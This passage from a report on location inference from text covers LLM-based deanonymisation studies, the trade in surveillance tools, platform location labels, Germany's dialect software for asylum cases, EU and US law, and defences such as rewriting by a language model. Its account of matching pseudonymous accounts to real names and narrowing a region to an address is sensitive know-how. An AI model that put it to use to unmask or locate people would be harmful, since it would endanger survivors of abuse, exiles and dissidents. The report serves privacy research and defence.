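- Reason: a stronger model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks the best match.
- Calibrate: the program ranks the matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

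| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| From a general Reddit film forum to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| From a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employers or forums, found less than 1% of people at 90% precision in the first and third tests. The reasoning step made a large difference. For LinkedIn, recall at 99% precision was 4.4% with search alone and 45.1% with the full procedure. However, in a separate analysis of how results change with the number of candidates, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% for the full procedure with the same 89,000 candidates, so the exact figure is uncertain.

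In the film test, people were also easier to find if they had discussed more of the same films in both places. The program found 3.1% of those who had discussed only one of the same films and 48.1% of those who had discussed at least ten.

The tests probably overstate how many ordinary users an attacker could find. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and both halves of a split Reddit account come from someone who saw no need to behave differently. Every person in the table also had a true match among the candidates. In real use, many won't. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

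precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)U)

where π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates, T is how often the attack finds it, F is how often it picks the wrong candidate for such a person, and U is how often it names somebody when there is no match. Suppose T is 50%, F is 5% and U is 1%. If half of the people have a match, 89% of the answers are right. If only one in a hundred does, the figure falls to 32%, and most of the people whom the attack names are the wrong ones.

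An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues simulated a case where one person in 10,000 had a match and estimated that an attack could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. They also extrapolated to a million candidates and estimated a recall of 35% for split Reddit accounts and 45% for LinkedIn, though they describe the Reddit estimate as coarse. The models they used date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

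### What part location plays

None of these tests isolates the effect of location. When Lermen and colleagues removed names and handles from the profiles, they left in places, even the name of a local café, because searching for a café reveals the city but doesn't identify the person. For the split Reddit accounts, the model was instructed to skip countries, which were considered too common to be useful, and to rank cities and regions among the most important traits. Location clearly helped, but measuring how much would require rerunning the test without it. The film test shows that a match is possible without location, since its profiles contained only film reviews. Its recall was by far the lowest, but missing location may not be the only reason, because the profiles also lacked jobs and hobbies.

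Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose inferred profiles looked most identifying and entered the details into LinkedIn's search filters, which left one to five LinkedIn profiles per user. Location was one of the filters for nine of the ten, usually alongside occupation. One user had a single match on location, occupation, education and gender, and the age and language also fitted. When they instead used the details that a single prompt to a language model had extracted for the same users, 37 to 89 profiles remained per user.

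They repeated the search with 35 other Reddit users, five at each of seven levels of activity. An average of 88 LinkedIn profiles fitted users with fewer than 300 comments, and 10 fitted those with more than 800. Groups of five are small, but the average fell steadily as activity rose. Even a short list does not identify the user, and some of the users may not have been on LinkedIn.

### From a region to a front door

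A region-level classifier returns only a region. If a guess counts as correct within 161 km, the person could be anywhere in an area of about 81,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Austria. Even a circle with a radius of 15 km, the median error for American users in Lutsai and Lampert's test, is about as large as Singapore and too big to search door by door.

There are two main ways to get from the region to an address. One is to find the author's name, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did, and look it up in a public directory or property register. Knowing the region helps separate people with the same name. A directory might list 400 people called Anna Nowak in the whole country but only two in the author's town.

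Posts can also reveal a precise location without naming it. If someone mentions the bakery downstairs, the number of the tram outside and the school across the road, those details fit only one or two buildings, which a reader can find on a map. A classifier that chooses among 75 regions isn't precise enough to find the building, but it may narrow the reader's search to a city. Routines are as revealing as addresses, because a stalker who reads that someone runs around the same lake every morning at six knows where and when to find them.

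A builder who tests only the classifier will miss part of the risk, because the region may be the one fact someone needs to locate a person from clues in their other posts. For example, a mention of "the tram outside" is little help until the reader knows the city.

### Who is most exposed

For most people, a correct guess of their country or city exposes little, because they share it with many thousands of others and many state it openly. Du and colleagues also found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive things about themselves tended to give fewer identifying details, so people seem to take some care when they post such things. That care does not protect them if a model can infer the missing details from how they write.

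The argument from large numbers also fails when the group is small. The blog Low Entropy gives the example of 100 people divided into a group of 99 and a group of one. Learning that someone is in the larger group supplies about 0.01 bits of information, but learning that they are in the group of one identifies them. The average exposure across all 100 people is therefore low, even though one of them can be identified.

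A location guess can come close to identifying someone in a small community. The EFF gives the example of an American ZIP code with 452 residents, where knowing the ZIP code provides almost 24 bits of identifying information. Adding a birthday leaves one or two people. In a village of that size, neighbours can recognise the author without the birthday, from a detail such as a story about a broken tractor.

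Speakers of a rare dialect can be exposed even when the location guess is wrong. If 5,000 people speak a dialect, recognising it gives 20.6 bits of identifying information, more than naming a city of 100,000. Suppose one speaker has moved from a mountain valley to Rotterdam. A classifier that answers with the valley gets the post's location wrong, but anyone who recognises the dialect has narrowed the writer down to 5,000 people, and a single mention of Rotterdam may reduce that to a handful. Standard tests can miss this risk. A classifier trained on few posts in the dialect will score badly on it, which makes its speakers seem protected, but a native speaker or a general-purpose language model may recognise the dialect at once.

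Revealing even the country can endanger an exile. A dissident may have told nobody whether they have left home, and a correct guess tells the people hunting them which country they are in. If the exile belongs to a language community of 2,000 people in the new country, language and country together supply 22 bits of identifying information. Others in that community may know the exile, and a hostile government can put pressure on those people or on relatives at home. Lermen and colleagues list dissidents, journalists, activists, whistleblowers and abuse survivors among those at risk when pseudonyms no longer hide who they are.

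Survivors of abuse differ from the others because the person looking for them usually already knows who they are. The 33-bit calculation is irrelevant to an ex-partner who recognises an account from its jokes or its photographs of a dog. The ex-partner lacks only the survivor's location, and a guess at the city may be enough to find them when combined with a profession, a child's school year or a place of worship.

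A wrong guess can also do harm, often to someone who didn't write the posts. If the hospital's manager decides that the anonymous nurse is a particular 34-year-old on the staff list, that person may lose their job over someone else's complaint. The risk is highest when the list is short enough that the manager is tempted to pick a name, but the evidence is too weak to identify the author.

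## Judging use by governments, platforms and companies

Governments and platforms can often get IP addresses, phone locations or account records, so guessing a user's location from the text of posts is less useful to them than to a stranger with a search engine. They can also run a classifier on millions of accounts, where even a small error rate produces thousands of wrong guesses.

### Documented surveillance

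Babel Street's 2018 patent, *Geospatial origin and identity based on dialect detection for text based media*, is the clearest sign that a surveillance company has considered locating people from their words alone. Babel Street is an American firm that sells monitoring software to government agencies. The patented method identifies the language of a text, looks for dialect words from a database, and shades the area of a map where people use each word. The shading is darkest where several areas overlap. For example, *delati* ("to work") in a Serbo-Croatian text points to Slovenia and western Croatia. The method estimates where writers come from, not where they are now. The inventors also suggest using it to catch people who pose as someone else.

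The patent includes a formula for what it calls a "probability surface value":

P = 1 − d / l

Here d is the area where people use the dialect and l is the area where they speak the language. If people use a word across 10,000 of a language's 200,000 square kilometres, P is 0.95. P ignores how many people live in the area and how often people elsewhere use the word, so it is not a probability in the usual sense. A tourist who quotes the word gets the same 0.95 as a native speaker, and an analyst who read this as a 95% chance could be badly misled.

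A patent does not prove that the company built the tool or that any agency used it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies* draws on records from American police departments. It lists Babel Street features such as searching in more than 200 languages and detecting sentiment in over 50, but does not mention locating authors by dialect.

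Two other companies sold location estimates for posts without geotags, but their sales material does not explain their methods. SnapTrends' *Detailed Overview of Unique Features* (2015), which is among the public papers of a Texas county, advertises approximate locations for 25–28% of public posts, including posts by people who had switched location services off. The company said this was 10 to 15 times the share its competitors could locate from geotags, which implies that only about 2–3% of posts had them. Dataminr's *Geospatial Analysis Application* (2016) advertises estimates for more than half of all public tweets to public-sector customers. Customers could filter tweets by user-reported location or by coordinates that Dataminr had predicted, and the brochure uses a student demonstration in Cape Town as its example.

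Geotags cannot account for coverage that wide. Profile fields could account for much of it, and the companies may have used the text of posts, users' contacts or both for the rest.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that a police intelligence centre in Los Angeles had access to Dataminr's application. Twitter then had Dataminr cut off all such centres, according to the ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers’ Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* (2016). Twitter (2016) told the ACLU in a letter that Dataminr's government product did not allow geospatial analysis. Twitter also cut off SnapTrends, which closed soon afterwards.

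Dataminr continued to send alerts to police. Sources told The Intercept (2020) that Dataminr staff had been under pressure to look for crime in particular neighbourhoods, streets and housing complexes. The company denied that its alerts were related to race or ethnicity. Staff can do this kind of work by searching for place names, without a model that predicts where users are.

The most direct official request for a location comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) describes contract documents in which ICE seeks a company to monitor social media for threats to the agency and count negative references to it. For people whose posts it flags, the company must supply a photograph, a partial legal name and a "possible city", among other details. It could get the city from a profile, a commercial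 database or a language model that has read the person's posts, but the published extracts do not specify a method. ICE issued a nearly identical document in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with a company called Barbaricum.

ICE's draft *Performance Work Statement* (October 2025) seeks social media analysis to help "identify and locate" people for deportation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 ICE was sending each contractor up to 50,000 names a month, and that the contractors were using databases and AI to find the people. These searches start with a name and look for an address, so guessing only the city, such as Houston, would add little.

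Several other tools clearly get locations from sources other than text. Babel Street's Locate X shows which phones were inside an area at a given time and where they went next (EPIC, 2021). ICE bought Webloc, which does much the same, and Tangles, a social media monitoring tool, for $2 million in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). A research project on forecasting civil unrest located about 92 million Twitter users through friends whose locations were known, with a median error of 6.65 km (infoDOCKET, 2015). That is far more accurate than most text-only results, and the method did not require reading any posts.

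Police tools can also be much cruder than the methods researchers study. A team at Oregon State University obtained logs from the police in Corvallis, Oregon, who subscribed to the service DigitalStakeout. The logs contained 7,240 links to public posts from 2016 and 2017. The main searches returned only geotagged tweets. Another search used profile locations, apparently with the word "Benton" because Corvallis is in Benton County, and returned tweets from Benton County in Washington State and from Bentonville, Arkansas. In 2018, while the police still subscribed, someone tweeted threats of a shooting on the university's campus, and the police learned of them from an anonymous tip.

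Eledroos and Crockford (2018) found that Boston police used the monitoring service Geofeedia to watch for everyday Arabic words. The police were treating a language as a reason for suspicion, without needing to infer anyone's location. A dialect classifier would let them treat a smaller group the same way.

These records are thin evidence of text-only location in surveillance. They show demand for it, a patented method and two products that may have used it in part, but no confirmed case of an agency locating people from their words alone. Such cases may exist, since agencies keep many methods secret. General-purpose language models have also made the technique cheap enough for an individual analyst to use without a contract that mentions it.

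### Platforms that display locations

On 28 April 2022, Sina Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began labelling every post and comment with a location based on the user's IP address. The label gives the province for users in China and the country for users abroad. Officials presented the policy as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference.

Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, measured what happened next. They had been monitoring 165 prominent government and media accounts, saving each new post's top comments about every five minutes for the first day. This let them capture many comments before censors deleted them. A fault in Weibo's rollout also revealed where people who had commented before the change were located. The table gives the average number of comments per post:

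| Comments by | Posts about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users abroad | International affairs | 0.41 | 0.78, then back to the earlier level |
| All users in China | A Chinese province | 8.21 | 0.42 |
| Users from other provinces | A Chinese province | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| Users from the same province | A Chinese province | 1.85 | 0.15 |

Under the policy, people in China stopped commenting on local affairs but went on discussing national and international ones. It did not deter users abroad. The last two figures in the "After" column add up to 0.57, more than the 0.42 for all users in China, so there is either an error or a difference in how the researchers calculated the averages. The fall is very large in either case.

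Yang and Xu attribute the fall mainly to hostility between users. Replies insulting people for their home region rose sharply, and almost all were between people from different provinces. In one exchange, a user from Fujian brought up "mafia" stereotypes about the north-east, and others answered with remarks about fraud in Fujian. The researchers think fear of the state is a less likely explanation, because it should have silenced people most about their own province, where the authorities could most easily punish them.

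The size of the initial drop does not support that argument. Comments from other provinces fell by 93% and those from the same province by 92%. Afterwards, people soon resumed commenting on their own province, while outsiders stayed away. That fits Yang and Xu's explanation, but people may also have been afraid of the authorities for a few days until they saw that nothing happened. The study covers only comments on prominent accounts in the weeks around the change, so it cannot show how people adapted over the following years.

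A province reveals very little about who wrote a post. Guangdong, for example, has more than 120 million inhabitants. Showing authors' provinces still changed what people were willing to write, because other users reacted to the label without needing to know who the author was.

X introduced a similar display on 21 November 2025. Its "About this account" page shows the country where an account is based, the date it joined and how often its username has changed. Human Rights Watch warns in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that this could help governments pursue critics who have fled abroad. Users can choose to show a region or continent instead of their country, according to Panda Security's *To what extent can users hide their location at X?* (2025). But the default is the country, so the choice protects only people who know about it. Government accounts are exempt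 for fear of terrorism against leaders, according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*.

X infers an account's location from where its user often connects, so the label can be wrong if the user travels or uses a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their IP address. One early label put Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, in Japan. Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an older way of estimating locations. He promised that accuracy would soon be "nearly 99.99%", according to Fortune (2025). Even at 99.99%, 10,000 of every 100 million accounts would have the wrong label.

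### What text adds to metadata

Metadata can expose a deception that a text-only model would miss. The researcher Darren Linvill had long suspected that the Iranian government controlled certain accounts that appeared to belong to British people discussing Scottish independence. When X introduced its labels, one of these accounts was marked "Connected via Iran Android App", as Huo (2025) reported. A classifier that worked perfectly on ordinary posts would probably have placed that account in Britain, because the people running it were trying to sound British.

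Text can also cast doubt on metadata. If an account's IP address is in Sweden but its author complains every morning about traffic in Minsk, the author may be using a VPN, or may have moved and still follow news from Minsk. A mismatch is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence of deceit. Linvill similarly used the labels to add to the evidence on accounts already under suspicion.

A country label also makes text more revealing. For the post "Qué calor en Valencia", the label would show whether the author was in Spain or Venezuela. An outsider can read the country from the label and then look for the city in the posts.

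Companies can combine text with metadata too. *Location Resolution of Social Media Posts* (Garcia, Ramos and Antonov, 2018), a patent application from the marketing company HYP3R, describes a way to find customers who were at a particular hotel or event. According to the application, relying on geotags could miss up to about 95% of the relevant posts. The method starts with a geotagged post and looks for related ones, such as posts by the same person within a certain period. It then compares their text, and sometimes their images, with other posts known to come from the same place. If someone tags a hotel at noon and writes "this pool!" at one o'clock, the method can place the second post at the hotel, although those words could have been written anywhere.

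An outsider trying to locate someone who leaves no useful metadata has little to go on except text. *No Place to Hide* (2019) found that the words of tweets could still reveal the location of Twitter users who switch off location services, avoid naming cities or landmarks, and hide their contacts. Photographs can also reveal location, through a separate technique described in Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026). Text inference is therefore most useful to those who cannot get a platform's data, such as a foreign government, a private investigator or an abuser, and it is the method most likely to locate people who tried not to be found.

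Platforms, by contrast, can analyse dialect to match posts with reviewers who understand them. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, by the consultancy BSR, examined Meta's conduct during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. It recommended sending Arabic posts that might break Meta's rules to reviewers who know the dialect and region. A Moroccan reviewer may misread a Palestinian idiom as a threat, so recognising the dialect could protect the post's author. Meta (2022) replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had committed in 2022 to implementing ten of BSR's 21 recommendations.

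Meta, then called Facebook, had patented a way to train dialect classifiers six years earlier (Huang, 2016, *Machine learning dialect identification*). To choose a reviewer, Meta needs only the dialect of the post. Storing a guess about where the author comes from is unnecessary and would turn a tool for fairer moderation into a record of people's origins.

### Screening a million accounts

Suppose an agency searches 1,000,000 accounts for people from one region, and 1% of the accounts really belong to such people. Its classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

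| | From the region | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged accounts belong to people from the region, because people from elsewhere outnumber them 99 to 1. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since the classifier labels about 949,500 of the million accounts correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

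Even if the classifier caught all 10,000 people from the region, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 17%. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.5% of people from elsewhere, rather than 5%, that share would rise to 65%. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the classifier flags people from outside the region, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

A flag raises the chance that an account is from the region from 1% to 15%. That may be a useful start for an aid agency estimating where to send a survey team. But a police force that treats every flagged user as a suspect would investigate more than five people from elsewhere for each one from the region.

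The wrong flags will also fall most often on people who write like those from the region, such as emigrants, their children and speakers of a similar dialect across the border. A search for people in Casablanca could easily flag the Moroccan in Paris who wrote about line 13. If the agency checks the flags by looking for more Moroccan vocabulary, it will find some and become more confident in the wrong location.

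Weaker accuracy in one language can concentrate the errors without changing the overall figures. Suppose 900,000 of the accounts write in language A and 100,000 in language B, and 1% of each group is from the region:

| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from the region whom the classifier finds | 92% | 72% | 90% |
| People from elsewhere whom it flags | 4% | 14% | 5% |
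| Correct flags | 8,280 | 720 | 9,000 |
| Wrong flags | 35,640 | 13,860 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19% | 5% | 15% |

The last column is the same as before, so a report that pooled the languages would show nothing unusual. But among people from elsewhere, those who write in language B are three and a half times as likely to be flagged as those who write in language A. People who write in language B hold 10% of the accounts but receive 28% of the wrong flags.

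A classifier that is unsure about language B may instead flag hardly anyone who writes in it. Suppose it finds 40% of the people from the region and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Police would then bother fewer people who write in language B. But relief workers using the same classifier in a flood would overlook 600 of the 1,000 language B writers in the affected region. Whether a false alarm or a miss does more harm depends on what happens to people after the prediction.

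Some groups are overrepresented in geotagged posts before any classifier is applied. The Oregon State University team judged from profiles that over 6% of the people who geotagged tweets in Corvallis were Black, compared with 1–2% of residents in the census. Judging race from a profile is unreliable, and the team warned against comparing the two figures directly. If the gap is real, though, a tool that treated every geotagged tweet equally would still monitor Black residents more closely than others.

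### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany is the best-documented case of a government inferring people's origin from their language. The German software analyses recorded speech, not text, so its error rates do not apply to social media posts. A few posts would usually be weaker evidence than such a recording.

Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains that the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) since 2017. BAMF uses it for asylum seekers over 14 whose identity documents are missing or look suspect. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialect groups (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), Dari and Persian. It returns percentages, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine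 and 5% Maghrebi.

BAMF says it uses the technology to give its staff an early indication of where someone comes from. When the office presented the technology in 2017, it called such tools "assistance systems" that show when to question a person more thoroughly, according to DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology*. A person still makes the decision, and the applicant can dispute the result at the hearing.

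The German government reported a recognition rate for Arabic dialects of 80% in 2017 and 87% in 2023, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. BAMF has also given the rate as "up to 85%", which could be the best result for a single dialect rather than the average. Researchers at a university in Nuremberg evaluated the system in 2024, but nobody had published the results by June 2026.

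Even software that identified every dialect correctly could not establish a person's country of origin. Levantine Arabic is the everyday language of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the software cannot expose a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian. It could also contradict an honest Syrian from Deir ez-Zor, in the east, where the local Arabic is closer to Iraqi. Verfassungsblog makes the same point about people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and refugees whose speech has changed after years abroad. These people's origins are also the hardest to establish by other means.

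As in other kinds of screening, most of the people flagged may be truthful if few applicants lie. Suppose 10,000 applicants take the test and 95% are truthful about where they come from. If the software's results contradict 15% of the truthful applicants and 85% of the others, they cast doubt on 1,425 truthful people and 425 untruthful ones, so only 23% of the contradictions would be justified. The real shares are unknown, and estimating them would require cases in which BAMF later established the applicant's origin by other means.

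Human decision-makers can correct such errors only if they know how common they are. BAMF staff get no proper training in how DIAS works or where it fails, according to Verfassungsblog, and BAMF cannot say exactly how much weight the DIAS result has in a decision. When an applicant has no documents, speech may be one of very few pieces of evidence, so an officer has little other evidence to weigh against a printed "85%". If the software contradicts an honest applicant, that person then faces a more suspicious interview. Applicants also receive too little information to challenge the software effectively, which may be one reason no court cases about it were pending in June 2026.

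Model quality is another weakness. BAMF last checked its training data properly in 2023 and has not bought new data since, although people's speech changes. It stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023 but still uses it for Persian and Dari. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who doubted from the start that this kind of analysis could work for these three languages, calling it "probably pretty much hopeless".

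Mrkaja (2025) investigated the office's digital tools in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* and concluded that they were expensive, prone to error and rarely helpful. Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland have still shown interest by joining a pilot project, but as of June 2026 only Germany was using such software in real cases.

### What the law covers

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that predicts the home cities of identifiable users is profiling them, even if it uses only public posts and its guesses are imprecise or wrong. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including to analyse or predict their "location or movements".

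The GDPR allows profiling that has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person, and gives people rights to information and, in many cases, to object. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on the result. By the same reasoning, a vendor of location scores may share responsibility with the official who acts on them. The ruling could also matter for DIAS if a court found that officers follow its percentages in practice.

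The GDPR sets stricter rules for data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal such a fact only indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian officials who had to publish their partners' names, which can reveal sexual orientation. A guess that someone speaks the dialect of a persecuted minority may well qualify, even if the developer labels it only as a region on a map, though a guess of "Leeds" rarely would. The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who posts in a dialect may not have meant to make their ethnicity public.

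In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. They would not change the definition of profiling, but they would narrow what counts as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic way to identify the person. A company that locates pseudonymous accounts might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. That argument would be weaker where language models can match such accounts to names for a few dollars.

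The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including requirements on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. These systems include those that help migration authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. Software that checks an applicant's claimed origin from speech or posts appears to fit that description. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not if they profile people as defined in the GDPR. Calling a tool an "assistance system" is therefore unlikely to be enough to avoid the rules.

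These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an authority buying such a system needs to check which date is in force. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities were already using have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. That later deadline could apply to DIAS.

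American states mostly regulate location data by its precision. California protects "precise geolocation" as sensitive if it comes from a device and places a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). Virginia's limit is 1,750 feet. A circle with either radius covers at most about one square kilometre, so a guess that only names a city is too coarse to be covered. Oregon has banned the sale of location data accurate to within 1,750 feet since 1 January 2026, but a company could still sell a list of users with the city a model inferred for each.

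Other parts of state law may apply to such a list. California counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them even if the business drew them from public sources. That right is of little use to someone who doesn't know the profile exists. The precision limits also fail to protect people who can be exposed by their city alone, such as the nurse hiding from an ex-partner.

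## Reducing the risk

People the law does not protect can change what they post, and companies and developers can limit what their models reveal.

### What authors can change

Each of the usual precautions removes some of the clues in the invented post about line 13 and leaves others:

| Precaution | Evidence it removes | What it leaves in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Removing place names | "Ligne 13" and "Casa" | *Safi*, *wallah* and a memory of a city with a better tram |
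| Paraphrasing | Exact wording, perhaps some slang | Line 13, Casablanca and its tram |
| Standardising dialect | *Safi* and *wallah* | Line 13, "Casa" and its tram |
| Posting less from one account | Clues in the author's other posts | Everything |

Removing place names hides a city better than a country, as Wong found on Reddit.

Writers also have to find the right words to remove. In *Beyond PII*, people rewrote short texts to hide personal facts, such as the writer's degree. Deleting "MBA" from one text worked, but another participant deleted "career-wise" and left "MBA" in. ChatGPT's rewrites prevented the personal fact from being inferred in 50% of texts. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details, succeeded in 24% when it replaced them and 12% when it made them vaguer, but its developers designed it for explicit details. These figures cover several attributes, not just location.

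Plain paraphrasing helps even less. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested a paraphrasing model and found that it barely improved privacy and considerably damaged the text. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, which often contains the clue. One example is a comment about walking over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. The shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the commenter was probably there, however the comment is worded.

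Posting less gives a model fewer clues to combine. In *Tagvisor*, Zhang, Humbert and colleagues (2018) used a random forest, an older kind of classifier, to predict the venue of Instagram posts from their hashtags alone. In New York, with 498 possible venues, the classifier was right for 70% of posts when its training data included other posts by the same people, and for 56% when it did not. Posts with a single hashtag were hard to place, and those with about seven were the easiest.

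A second account protects users less than it seems to, because Lermen and colleagues could often match two halves of one person's Reddit history. Deleting old posts doesn't remove copies that others have already archived.

### The cost of writing without dialect

Rewriting a dialect post in the standard language removes regional spelling, vocabulary and grammar, but not topics or place names. In the 2021 Arabic competition, the organisers' classifier did poorly on both dialect and standard Arabic, but only slightly worse on standard Arabic. Switching to standard Arabic may therefore do less to hide an author's location than the author hopes.

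Masking names, in turn, leaves much of the dialect evidence. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, fine-tuned three models to recognise nine varieties of English and Spanish. They did this once with the original texts and once after masking the names of people, places and organisations and adding random misspellings at a rate of 5%:

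| Model | F1, original text | F1, masked and misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The most accurate model lost the least. Goswami and colleagues also trained classifiers to recover personal attributes, such as dialect or gender, from the models' internal vectors. On the dialect task, the classifiers were right 68–72% of the time. Each model has only one such score, so it is unclear whether masking made this attack harder.

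A survey of 203 papers on social media text reported that 69% of those on dialect identification posed a risk of revealing people's location or social status. That figure must be approximate, because the survey counted 24 such papers, and 16 of 24 is 67% while 17 is 71%. It also reported that, in work on dialects and native languages, style and sentence structure made even anonymised text traceable in 55% of cases.

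Asking people to give up their dialect online has real drawbacks. A Moroccan who wrote to friends in standard Arabic would sound as formal as a newsreader. Speakers of a rare dialect would also bear more of the burden, since they may have to change almost every sentence, while people who grew up speaking the standard language have little to change.

Dialect speakers may already feel pressure to write in the standard language, since Goswami and colleagues note that software for detecting offensive language often flags dialect as toxic. If they stop posting in dialect, developers will have fewer examples for training moderation and translation tools, which may then get worse for the people who still use it. Switching to the standard language makes sense for a dissident's one sensitive account, but it is poor general advice.

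### Typos and decoys

Some people try to confuse the software instead. *Catch Me If You Can* (Dogan, Altun and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of doing this on two models that predict where Twitter users live. Both models combined word counts with a network of which users mention each other. The test users came from GeoText, the collection of American tweets that Eisenstein and colleagues assembled in 2010.

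First, the researchers altered up to four random words in every tweet by the test users, for example by shuffling letters, inserting spaces or writing "r!ghts" for "rights". This hardly affected the model that relied more on the network and made the other somewhat less accurate. Removing hashtags had no effect on either. The researchers then gave each user 10% to 50% more tweets. Extra tweets about another place, such as "Hawaii is beautiful!", made little difference, but extra tweets mentioning other users cut the models' performance by almost half. Because mentioning random strangers is spam, Dogan and colleagues suggest interacting with friends, celebrities or local news outlets in different places.

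These results are a poor guide to text-only models. Typos could reduce a text-only model's accuracy more, because it has no network to rely on. Decoy mentions would have no network to disrupt, although the model might use the name of a local newspaper as a clue. The typos were in random words, most of which probably had nothing to do with location. A model that counts words ignores a spelling that was not in its training data, whereas a transformer may still use parts of it.

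Dogan and colleagues did test transformers, but only on predicting whether a tweet was for or against something, such as feminism. Three of the researchers altered 82 tweets by hand, making nine versions of each. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols turned a correct BERT prediction into a wrong one in 33% of trials, while using synonyms did so in 7%. Well-placed typos might also cause errors in a location model built on BERT, but current general-purpose models probably handle them much better.

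Typos can also make a post hard to read. When the researchers shuffled the letters of two words per tweet, two of the five tweets they checked became unreadable. They tested English tweets and used models trained on unaltered text. An attacker who expected typos could correct the spelling first.

Tagvisor, which Zhang and colleagues built to protect Instagram users, makes more targeted changes. It keeps a location classifier on the user's device and tries hiding hashtags, replacing them with similar ones or making them more general, such as "coffee shop" for "Starbucks". It then suggests the set of hashtags closest in meaning to the original that makes the classifier predict the wrong location. Replacement gave the best set in 85% of cases.

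In New York, changing at most two hashtags reduced accuracy from 70% to 3.8%, worse than always guessing the most popular venue (5.3%). Accuracy could fall this low because Tagvisor's changes were designed to fool the same classifier that the researchers used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers cannot learn from the altered hashtags, because users who want to hide their location won't attach it to the post. But an attacker could run Tagvisor on posts with known locations and train a new classifier on the results.

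### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also find the revealing passages and rewrite them. In the 2024 method by Staab and colleagues, one model guesses the writer's personal attributes and explains its reasoning, and a second model uses that explanation to rewrite the text. The two steps are then repeated. GPT-4 anonymized text better after two rounds with this feedback than after five rounds without it.

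They tested the method on real Reddit comments by 426 people, with GPT-4 as both rewriter and attacker. Across eight attributes, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after masking with the Azure tool from their 2023 study, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. The table shows the results for location, along with how well 50 people thought the meaning survived in a separate set of synthetic texts:

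| | Azure masking | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 24.6% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Right state | 14.3% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Right country | 59.2% | 61.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Meaning preserved (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

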